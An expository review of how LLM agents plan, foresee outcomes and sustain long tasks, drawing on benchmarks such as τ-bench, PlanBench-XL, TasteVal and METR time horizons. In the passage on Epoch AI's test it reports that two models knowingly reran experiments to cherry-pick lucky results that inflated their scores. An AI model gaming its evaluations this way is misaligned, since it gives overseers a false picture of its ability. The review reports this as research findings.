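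Researchers have disagreed about whether ReAct works because of its written reasoning. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced ReAct's success in AlfWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task. Small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could lower performance. But *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) found that writing a thought before each action helped strong models with customer-service tasks even when the prompt contained no worked examples, so similar examples cannot explain that improvement.

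In the same tests, *function calling* worked better than either text format. For function calling, developers train models to write calls in a fixed format that software can execute directly. Most agents now use this method.

### Writing a full plan and then executing it

A second pattern separates planning from acting:

1. The model writes the whole itinerary, with the expected time and cost of each step.
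2. A program or another model checks that the steps fit together and that the total is under 3,000 yuan.
3. An executor, which may be a simpler model, makes the bookings in order.

The check happens before the agent spends any money. Independent steps, such as looking up trains and museum hours, can also run at the same time. However, a plan written before any tool calls relies on guesses about prices and availability. An agent can avoid much of this problem by doing all its searches before writing the plan, though it still cannot be sure that a booking will succeed.

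Zhang and colleagues observed a similar trade-off between speed and care. GPT-5.1 tended to send many calls at once, while GPT-5.2 worked step by step. GPT-5.2 scored 12.7% higher but needed nearly ten times as many turns. Since these are different models, working step by step may not be the reason for the higher score.

### Splitting the goal between several agents

For a large task, a coordinator can give each part to a different agent:

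1. The coordinator divides the budget, allowing 650 yuan for transport, 900 for the hotel, and 1,450 for food and sights.
2. Three agents search at the same time, each with its own tools and its own record of results.
3. The coordinator combines their proposals and checks the whole trip.

Each agent has less to read, which helps when there are thousands of trains, hotels and restaurants to consider. But the agents' tasks depend on each other. The transport agent cannot work out taxi fares until the hotel agent has chosen a hotel, and a budget split that looked sensible at the start may turn out to be wrong.

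Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PlanBench-XL*, argue that multi-agent designs help divide up work but do not solve the harder problem of discovering unstated subgoals and changing the plan as results arrive. They did not test such designs. DeepPlanning, PlanBench-XL and τ-bench all test a single agent that chooses its calls as it goes, so their scores cannot show which of the three patterns works best.

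### What triggers a new plan?

Suppose the agent has bought the train tickets and then finds that the hotel has just sold out. The cheapest suitable alternative costs 540 yuan a room and is further from the sights, which adds 12 yuan in taxi fares. The agent can still rescue the trip by replacing a lunch at 99 yuan a person with one at 53.

| Cost in yuan | Original plan | New hotel only | New hotel and cheaper lunch |
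|---|---|---|---|
| Trains (already paid) | 402 | 402 | 402 |
| Taxis | 211 | 223 | 223 |
| Hotel | 882 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Meals | 1,338 | 1,338 | 1,200 |
| Entry tickets | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 2,923 | 3,133 | 2,995 |

The agent has two reasons to replan here. The first booking fails with an error message, which is easy to notice. The new hotel would then put the trip 133 yuan over budget, but no tool reports this because the booking would still succeed. The agent finds out only if it adds up the total again.

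An agent can also replan when a result contradicts an assumption, such as when a museum turns out to be closed on Mondays, or when the request changes, such as when a fourth friend joins. It can also replan when several calls in a row have brought it no closer to the goal.

A good repair changes only what depends on the new fact. The new hotel affects the taxi rides, the timetable and the total, but the agent does not need to search for trains again. The tickets are now part of the current state, and it has to plan around them.

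The control pattern determines how an agent replans. An agent that decides one call at a time can change course after any result, but it may fail to recheck the budget. A plan-then-execute system needs a rule for when the executor should stop and request a new plan. In a system with several agents, the hotel agent might report failure because no room fits its 900-yuan allowance, even though the trip is still affordable. Only the coordinator can move money from the food budget.

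### Tests of planning with limited time and money

*TravelPlanner* (2024) was an early test of this kind. Its 1,225 travel requests vary in trip length and the number of fixed requirements. For each request, agents have to collect information with tools and produce a plan that meets every requirement. GPT-4 managed this for only 0.6% of the requests. Zhang and colleagues criticise the benchmark because its plans are set out by day rather than by minute, so it cannot properly check whether travellers have time to get from one place to the next.

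DeepPlanning is a benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team. It has 120 travel tasks, each in both Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks in English. The travel plans give a time and a cost for every step. In the shopping tasks, the agent has to find the best combination of products and coupons, and choosing a more expensive item can sometimes lower the total by making a coupon valid.

The researchers built each task backwards from its solution. For a trip, they chose the cities and dates, then added personal requirements, such as a flight after 7:00. Next they added obstacles that an agent can discover only by making a tool call, such as a closed attraction or a flight with too few seats. They adjusted the database until exactly one best solution remained.

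A language model converts each itinerary into a fixed format, and a program then scores it. The common-sense score covers eight areas, including opening hours, travel times and whether costs are added correctly. The personal score is all or nothing. A trip counts as fully correct only if it gets full marks on both scores, and a shopping cart only if it contains exactly the right products. The table gives percentages from Qwen's *DeepPlanning* leaderboard.

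| Model | Common-sense score | Personal score | Fully correct trips | Fully correct carts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.1 | 80.3 | 61.5 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 88.5 | 83.3 | 35.0 | 61.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 79.3 | 70.9 | 22.7 | 51.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, without reasoning | 67.5 | 58.8 | 6.7 | 46.0 |

Opus 4.6 produced far more fully correct trips than GPT-5.2, although both of its partial scores were lower. Its mistakes were concentrated in fewer trips. It got most trips entirely right and made several mistakes in the rest, while GPT-5.2 often made just one or two mistakes in a trip that was otherwise correct. Among trips that were not fully correct, GPT-5.2 passed about 82% of the common-sense areas on average, and Opus 4.6 about 64%. The number of fully correct trips is the more useful measure, because a plan that makes a traveller miss the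 last train is of little use even if the rest of it is good.

With reasoning, Opus 4.5 produced more than three times as many correct trips as it did without, and it made 73 tool calls per trip instead of 80. GPT-5.2 made about 224 calls per trip.

The leaderboard was last updated in March 2026, so it has no scores for the stronger models released since then. That update corrected some answers and changed several shopping tasks, which raised GPT-5.2's shopping score from 54.2% to 61.4%. The tools in the travel tasks only look up information. Agents never make a booking, so the test cannot show whether they could recover from the sold-out hotel.

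### A test of finding tools and working around broken ones

PlanBench-XL tests recovery more directly. Its 327 retail tasks come with 1,665 tools, and the agent cannot see the full list. For example, if a customer gives a name and asks about a refund, the agent might find one tool that looks up an order number from a name and another that looks up a refund status from an order number. The real tasks are longer, and the shortest solution to each takes five to nine calls.

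At each turn, the agent can search for tools, call one it has found or give its final answer. It can search forwards from a name to find what information tools can return for it, or backwards from a refund status to find which tools return it and what inputs they need. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the known answer and comes from a valid tool result.

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63% and GPT-5.4 52%. The researchers capped output at 8,192 tokens, which may have lowered the scores of models that reason at length.

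Weak models searched almost entirely forwards. Llama-3.1-8B made more than 16 forward searches for every backward one and solved none of the tasks. Across the ten models, those that searched backwards more often were usually more accurate, with a correlation of 0.80. This fits the idea that the agent has to work out its subgoals from the final goal. However, stronger models could be better at everything, including searching backwards, so the correlation does not prove that backward search caused their higher accuracy.

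In a second version of the test, the researchers replaced some useful tools with faulty ones but always left at least one way to solve the task. A faulty tool might return an error message, return a wrong value without warning, or perform a related but different function. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 52% to around 30% when only one solution remained, and to 11% when that solution was the longest.

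Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that agents replan poorly. But part of the drop is probably due to the number of calls, since tasks that needed more calls were generally harder even when every tool worked. An agent forced onto the longest route has to replan and also make more calls.

### A test of serving customers reliably

In τ-bench ("tau-bench", for "tool-agent-user"), an agent helps customers of an online shop or an airline. A language model plays the customer. The agent can talk to the customer, use tools to read and change a database, and consult the company's rules. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

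One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, and the customer prefers whichever saves more money. The agent has to work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell the customer both amounts, and then request only the return. If it requests the exchange first, it cannot correct the mistake.

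A program compares the final database with the one correct result and checks that the agent gave the customer the required information. This is fast and objective, but Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the shop's rules by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm it, and still pass.

A company that handles thousands of requests needs an agent that succeeds every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* separate attempts at the same task. If each attempt has an 80% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding in all four of four attempts is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A more common measure, *pass@k*, is the chance of at least one success, which here would be 99.8%.

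To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. They then work out what share of all possible groups of *k* attempts contains only successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. If an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts, there are 70 ways to choose four of them, and 15 of these contain no failure. The estimate for that task is 15/70, or 21%.

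Pass^k is more informative than the 41% calculation suggests, because it is averaged over tasks. The table compares two imaginary agents that each succeed in 80% of attempts.

| Agent | pass^1 | pass^4 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of success on every task | 80% | 41% | 17% |
| Always solves 80% of tasks, never solves the others | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The first agent is unpredictable everywhere. The second has fixed gaps, which a company could find and route to human staff.

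Real agents fall in between. In 2024, GPT-4o had a pass^1 of 61% on the retail tasks and a pass^8 of just under 25%. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%. So it solved some tasks very reliably, but it was still far too inconsistent to use without supervision.

Newer models have largely mastered the older kinds of task. On the telecom tasks added in a later version of the benchmark, LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* page lists a best score of 99.3%. The original airline tasks are also a poor guide because 24 of the 50 have known faults, according to Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page. Some of the answer keys, for example, required agents to cancel flights against the airline's rules. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since corrected many tasks.

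*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, March 2026) is a harder banking version that gives agents 698 documents about the bank's products and procedures. Some tools are mentioned only in these documents, so an agent that misses the right page does not know it can take the action. The 97 tasks need 1 to 33 calls each, and nearly 10 on average.

The best agent solved 25.5% of these tasks on a single attempt, and none had a pass^4 above 13.4%. Even when the researchers supplied the documents needed for each task, the best score was 39.7%. Besides finding information, the agents had trouble applying the rules and keeping track of changes to the customer's accounts.

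The best score has since roughly doubled. The *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page from Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, lists Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The Code reported that Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its main index, so the newest Claude and GPT models may be missing from this ranking.

### How the plans fail

A low score can hide very different failures, and researchers have measured some of them much more directly than others.

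| Failure | Example on the Nanjing trip | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missed constraint | The total comes to 3,133 yuan | Automatic checks and researchers' labels |
| Wrong tool | The agent searches for flights when it needs a taxi fare | Comparison of each call with the valid solutions |
| Wrong order | The agent buys train tickets before checking hotels | Individual cases |
| Unnoticed error | The agent adds a false fare to the total | Tracking of false values through later calls |
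| Stopping early | The agent gives up when the hotel sells out | Classification of final responses |

**Missed constraints.** Zhang and colleagues labelled the problems in 140 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. They found 153 problems with the plan as a whole, such as overlapping times or a poor combination of coupons, and 107 cases in which the agent overlooked an unstated limit, for example by booking four people on a flight with two seats left. An attempt could have several problems, so these counts do not give the share of attempts that failed for each reason.

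The researchers conclude that agents are bad at checking a whole plan and backtracking. They infer this from the finished plans, and a misunderstood request could sometimes produce the same mistakes. Jung, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Truly Plan?*, tested models on 204 travel-planning scenarios and found that stating the problem in mathematical form made most models more accurate. Some missed constraints may therefore come from how models interpret the request.

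In PlanBench-XL, Liu and colleagues checked whether each call produced information that some valid solution needed. In failed runs, 78% of the calls that didn't produce such information came after the agent had already found a more useful tool, so the usual problem was choosing badly among the tools it had found. The agents tended to choose tools from their most recent searches, even when an earlier search had found a better one.

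The researchers also report that in most of its failed runs, GPT-5.4 began well, then made an unhelpful call and made no further progress. Only 3% of failures across four models involved a recovery followed by another problem. They conclude from this that agents rarely recover, but the figure covers only failed runs, so it leaves out any agent that took a wrong turn, recovered and solved the task.

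On τ-bench, GPT-4o often chose the right kind of tool but gave it the wrong inputs. These mistakes, together with giving customers wrong or incomplete information, made up 55% of the 36 failures the researchers examined.

**Wrong order.** None of these studies counts ordering mistakes separately. τ-bench checks only the final database and the information that the customer received, so a wrong order matters only if it makes one of these wrong. Yao and colleagues describe a clear case in which a customer wanted to exchange more than one item. The rules said that the agent could use the exchange tool only once and had to list every item in that call. The agent exchanged one item first and then could not exchange the other.

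Agents often miss tool errors that come without an error message. In PlanBench-XL, no agent used an error message as an input to a later call. But when a faulty tool returned a wrong value without warning, GPT-5.4 passed it to a later call 56% of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B did so 76% of the time. One wrong value can then cause errors in every call that depends on it.

GPT-5.4 ended 77% of its failed runs by stating that it could not find the answer, although the prompt specified that every task had a solution. Gemini 3.5 Flash usually failed by continuing to search without making progress, and Llama-3.3-70B usually failed by giving a wrong answer.

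Liu and colleagues tested whether more persistence would help agents that gave up early, using the version with faulty tools. Whenever an agent tried to finish with a wrong answer, they told it to keep exploring, up to five times per task. Most models improved by less than five percentage points, even though the agents could infer from the instruction that their answer was wrong. This suggests that most of these agents stopped early because they did not know how to proceed, and that stopping was not the reason they failed.

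## How well do agents foresee the results of their actions?

An agent booking the trip to Nanjing would do better if, before paying for something non-refundable, it could predict the consequences. Foresight here means using predictions to make choices. An agent can lack foresight because its predictions are wrong or because it ignores accurate predictions when it chooses.

### Previewing an action with a language model

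Most websites have no simulator that tree search could use, but a language model has read about so many of them that it can often guess what a click will do. Reasoning via Planning, a method that Hao and colleagues published in 2023, gave one model two jobs. The model proposed actions and also predicted the state that each would produce, and Monte Carlo tree search used these predictions in place of a simulator. WebDreamer, from Gu and colleagues in 2024, brought the idea to web pages:

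1. The model proposes several actions, such as clicking "Book" or opening the cancellation policy.
2. For each action, it describes in words how the page would change.
3. It scores how much closer each imagined result is to the goal.
4. The agent carries out the action with the best score and starts again from the real page.

In the second step, the model is prompted to list only the elements that would appear, disappear or change, much like the list of effects in a PDDL action. An agent that calls tools could use such previews in the same way. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, notes that a call can change things the agent cannot see directly, and suggests predicting the call's outcome before making it.

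Agents do not reliably predict the results of their actions. *From Word to World* (2025) tested models on SciWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted the next state correctly 57% of the time, and 73% after seeing three examples. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, accuracy levelled off at around 55% even with examples. Predicting a shop's next page is harder than answering the progression questions in ACPBench Hard, because the page depends on a catalogue the model has never seen, while the ACPBench Hard prompt states every effect of an action. Training on recorded transitions improved accuracy a great deal, even for fairly small models.

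Errors also build up when a model predicts several steps in a row. If each prediction has a 73% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all five steps of a five-step forecast are right only about 21% of the time. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that language models have particular trouble with arithmetic and with changes in the environment that the agent doesn't cause. The Nanjing trip involves both, since the agent has to add up costs and a hotel can sell out while it is looking at trains.

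Accuracy is a crude measure, though, because some errors matter more than others. Predicting "only 2 rooms left" when the page reads "2 rooms remaining" is harmless, but getting the whole page right except for the word "non-refundable" is a serious mistake. *MemWM* (2026) therefore recommends checking whether a prediction preserves the facts that affect behaviour. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) argues that a prediction should also help the agent tell competing actions apart. "A page with hotel details will open" could be true of two different buttons, in which case it wouldn't help the agent choose between them.

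Other tests measure whether predictions stay usable over many steps. *GUI-CC* (2026) feeds each predicted screen back in as the starting point for the next, and checks whether a sequence of actions that worked in the real program can still be carried out on the predicted screens. *From Word to World* has an agent work out its actions in an environment simulated by the model, then runs those actions in the real one. If they succeed on 40% of tasks, and an agent working directly in the real environment succeeds on 50%, the model's consistency ratio is 0.8.

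Evidence is mixed on whether previewing the results of actions helps agents make better decisions. In *Computer-Using World Model* (2026), previews helped agents avoid repeatedly choosing actions that left the screen unchanged. Knowing that a menu would open mattered more than having an accurate picture of it, and agents did better with the study's own world model than with an image generator that drew more realistic screens. But *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that agents with access to a simulator hesitated, over-analysed and misread its output. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026), which adapted WebDreamer's prompt to desktop software, found little gain for agents that already had a tutorial. A tutorial largely describes the result of each step, so there was probably little left to predict.

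A clear improvement in an agent's choices would not prove that it had foreseen anything. Some systems choose better by ranking possible actions according to how promising they look, without predicting the next state. Better evidence of foresight would be that the agent chooses differently when only the predicted result changes.

### Predicting its own success

Before starting a long task, an agent should also have some idea of whether it can finish. Its predictions are *calibrated* if it completes about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance, and likewise for every other percentage. A common measure of error is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

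Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the predicted probability of success, and *o* is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. Suppose three agents each attempt four tasks and complete two of them.

| Agent | Prediction for each task it completes | Prediction for each task it fails | Average prediction | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
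| B | 90% | 70% | 80% | 0.25 |
| C | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.01 |

B's score, for example, is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.49 + 0.49) / 4 = 0.25, the same as A's, but the two agents have opposite faults. A is calibrated but cannot tell which tasks it will complete. B ranks every task it completes above every task it fails, but it is overconfident, since it expects to complete 80% of the tasks and completes half. Many researchers therefore report overconfidence separately from *discrimination*, which they often measure as the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 50%.

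Language models tend to overestimate how often they will succeed, and they are weak at distinguishing the tasks they can do from those they can't. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 short Python problems, and separately had them try. The researchers had to switch off hidden reasoning, because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the problem before making its prediction. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which problems they could solve. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, although Claude models improved from one generation to the next.

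In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine coding contracts in a row. A success earned $1 and a failure cost $1, and they chose the problems so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model with perfect foresight would average 50 cents per contract offered. The models saw the result of each contract they accepted. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon learned to turn down about half of the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and roughly broke even.

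Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious, which let it use its existing ability to tell the problems apart. That ability did not improve. Agent B shows how this works. When the possible gain and loss are equal, it makes sense to accept any contract with a better than 50% chance of success, so B accepts all four and earns nothing. If B learns to accept only contracts above 80%, it earns $2 with the same predictions.

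Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given the chances of success the models had stated. In this experiment, the models did act on their predictions, and the main problem was that those predictions were too optimistic.

The third experiment tested whether agents judge their chances better as they get further into a task. They worked on 499 real software problems and made a new prediction after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they went on to fail. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling successes from failures at the end than after the first call, and reasoning models did no better than the others. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date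 from late 2025, so current models may do better.

Models can be overconfident even after finishing a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model's estimates of its chance of having succeeded averaged 77%, but it had succeeded only 22% of the time. An agent this overconfident has little reason to check its work or ask for help. Estimating 77% for every task would have given it a Brier score of 0.47, worse than the 0.17 from estimating 22% every time, which requires no ability to tell tasks apart. Adversarial prompting reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

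### Choosing an informative experiment

A research agent has to decide which experiment to run next. If it can confidently predict a result, it can use the computing time for an experiment whose outcome it doesn't know. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight unpublished problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second agent, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each run had up to 40 hours on one high-end graphics chip.

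Twenty-four human experts, at least two for each problem, worked with the same coding agent and computing budget. Each model was then compared with the best human attempt. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model was counted as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

The efficiency score also reflects how well a model interprets results, so Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately. They gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs, along with the scores of the experiments that came before each one, and asked them to predict its score. They scaled the errors by how much scores in that run usually changed. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61, and random variation between repeated runs makes an error below about 0.21 impossible.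 The best models' average error is about halfway between these two figures. They can therefore partly foresee an experiment's result, although this test does not show that they use such predictions when choosing what to run.

There is tentative evidence that agents can foresee the results of their actions. When the software made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, the model often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping early before it ran an experiment. It became 1.38 times as efficient, but the confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain may be due to chance.

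The models could also see a score after each experiment, which gave them a clear goal. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had seen their scores, so this comparison is unfair to the model, and with only four problems the drop is not statistically significant. The drop is still a reason for caution, because researchers often have to invent their own measure of progress.

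A test by the research group Epoch AI had a much less favorable result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked two models to invent a new method for training language models, then compared their methods with one from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

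| | TasteVal | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Raise the score on eight set problems | Invent a training method |
| Who writes the code | A separate agent | The model being tested |
| Computing budget | 40 GPU-hours per run | 3,000 GPU-hours per model |
| Internet access | Yes | No |
| Human comparison | Best expert attempt with the same budget | A published method already known to work |

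The results are compatible, because a model can do well on TasteVal without inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the solutions that models had submitted, and it found none with a structural component new to the literature. The experts' solutions had none either, and most of them combined existing techniques, as did most of the models' more efficient solutions. Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw the same pattern in its own research tests, where models differed greatly in which experiments they chose but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

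Epoch AI's test also required the models to do everything themselves, so a low score could come from weak ideas, poor coding or misread results. Fable 5.1, a later model, seems to have learned about the human method in training, but it gave up on implementing it after several experiments went badly. It may have concluded too quickly from those results that the method didn't work. On TasteVal, the same model was about 1.7 times as efficient as the experts, although the confidence interval includes 1.

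In both tests, models handled random variation badly. In TasteVal, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 did repeat near-identical runs, but did so to pick the luckiest results. Their reasoning shows that both recognised this would falsely inflate their scores. They had foresight in the narrow sense that they correctly predicted the effect of the extra runs and ran them for that reason.

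### Forecasting events in the world

In forecasting contests, participants estimate the probability of events they usually cannot influence, such as an election result or a change in interest rates. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares AI systems ("bots") with a team of professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). The bots had trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

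The bots do better as a team than alone. On the individual leaderboard, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. A larger team is not necessarily better, since a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of likely parity, arguing that an AI whose forecasts track market prices will overreact whenever the market does. It adds that language models have not matched superforecasters in the company's work for clients. Good Judgment admits that this is a small sample, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

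Even if bots do match the best human forecasters, that is weak evidence that they can plan. Forecasting means estimating what will happen, but planning requires comparing what would happen under each action the agent could take. For the Nanjing trip, a forecaster might put the chance that the hotel sells out tonight at 60%. To decide what to book first, the agent needs to estimate the chance that the trip works out if it books the hotel before the trains, and the chance if it books the trains first. A bot could predict very well whether the hotel will sell out, by copying a prediction market or looking up how often it has sold out before, and still be unable to make the other two estimates.

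In a forecasting contest, the forecaster only has to submit a number. The contest does not test whether the forecaster would act on that number, or could find a sequence of actions that made a good outcome more likely. An agent that forecasts well has better information to plan with, but it still has to think of possible actions and choose between them.

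## How long a task can an agent carry through?

An agent that chooses each step well can still fail at a long task, because every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ. With *p* at 99%, the agent has about an even chance of completing 69 steps, and raising *p* to 99.9% increases that to 693 steps.

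### How errors add up, and how repair changes the sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to give the longest task that an agent completes with probability *s*:

*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

When mistakes are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent has an even chance of finishing. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% increases that length from 69 steps to 138, but the improvement would be hard to see in a test of single steps. Scores on short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is. By the same formula, an agent with 99% accuracy per step can attempt only 22 steps if it needs an 80% chance of finishing.

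The formula leaves out that real agents can notice and fix mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but repairs 90% of those mistakes, only 0.1% of its steps leave an unrepaired mistake. The table does not count the extra steps that repairs take.

| Steps with a mistake | Mistakes repaired | Steps completed at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 69 |
| 1% | 50% | 138 |
| 1% | 90% | 693 |
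| 0.1% | none | 693 |

One of the last two agents rarely makes mistakes and the other is good at catching them, but a test that only records whether an agent finished would not show this difference.

An agent can fix a mistake only if it notices in time, and the agents in PlanBench-XL often missed wrong values that came without an error message.

### What happens when the model already has the plan

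The formula also assumes that the error rate stays the same throughout the task. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigns five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 17 and "chair" is −5, the total after those two words is 12. The list of words supplies the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, so any failure must be in execution.

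Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation record to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The models made more new mistakes when the record contained more old ones, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. A language model learns to continue text in the way that best fits what came before, so errors in the record make further errors more likely. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on turn 100 when the record was correct, but they also got worse when it contained errors.

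The Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Deleting the earlier turns also helped the models that did not reason, but asking them to check their own work only partly fixed the problem.

In a final experiment, the researchers gave all the words at once and found the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model got much beyond six words. With it, the longest lists were 120 words for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, and 2,176 for GPT-5.

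An agent with a calculator could do all of this without error, and these models are more than a year old. The experiment still helps in interpreting other tests, because scores fell as the problems got longer even though the models were given the whole plan. Many researchers have taken this kind of decline as a sign that models cannot plan or reason.

### How METR measures the length of a task

Counting steps works for adding numbers, but there is no natural way to count the steps in fixing a program. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures length in human working time instead. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR estimates it in three steps:

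1. Skilled people attempt each task while METR times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. The model, in a scaffold, attempts each task several times, typically six to eight. A program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve is

*P* = σ(*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))

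where σ is the same S-shaped function that item response theory uses, *t* is the length of the task in human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 8 hours and *β* is 0.6. For a 2-hour task, the difference between the logarithms is 2, so *P* = σ(1.2), or about 77%. For a 32-hour task it is about 23%.

For the model to succeed 80% of the time (*P* = 0.8), the part inside σ must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task length is 8 hours halved 2.31 times, or about 1.6 hours. If the same curve held at higher reliability, the 99% horizon would be under two and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take far more tasks, most of them very short.

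The time *t* is how long the task takes a person, not how long the agent runs. A model with an 8-hour horizon has not necessarily worked for 8 hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, so someone who already knows the project might need much less time. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do them at once.

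A model with a 2-hour horizon can have different chances of success on different 2-hour tasks. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range close to GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The record since 2025

The original paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates using 228 tasks instead of 170. The estimated doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and for those released since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

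The table gives 50% horizons on the revised tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

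METR published the first four figures before March 2026, when it corrected a mistake in its calculations. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

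The same update included tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on some of these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

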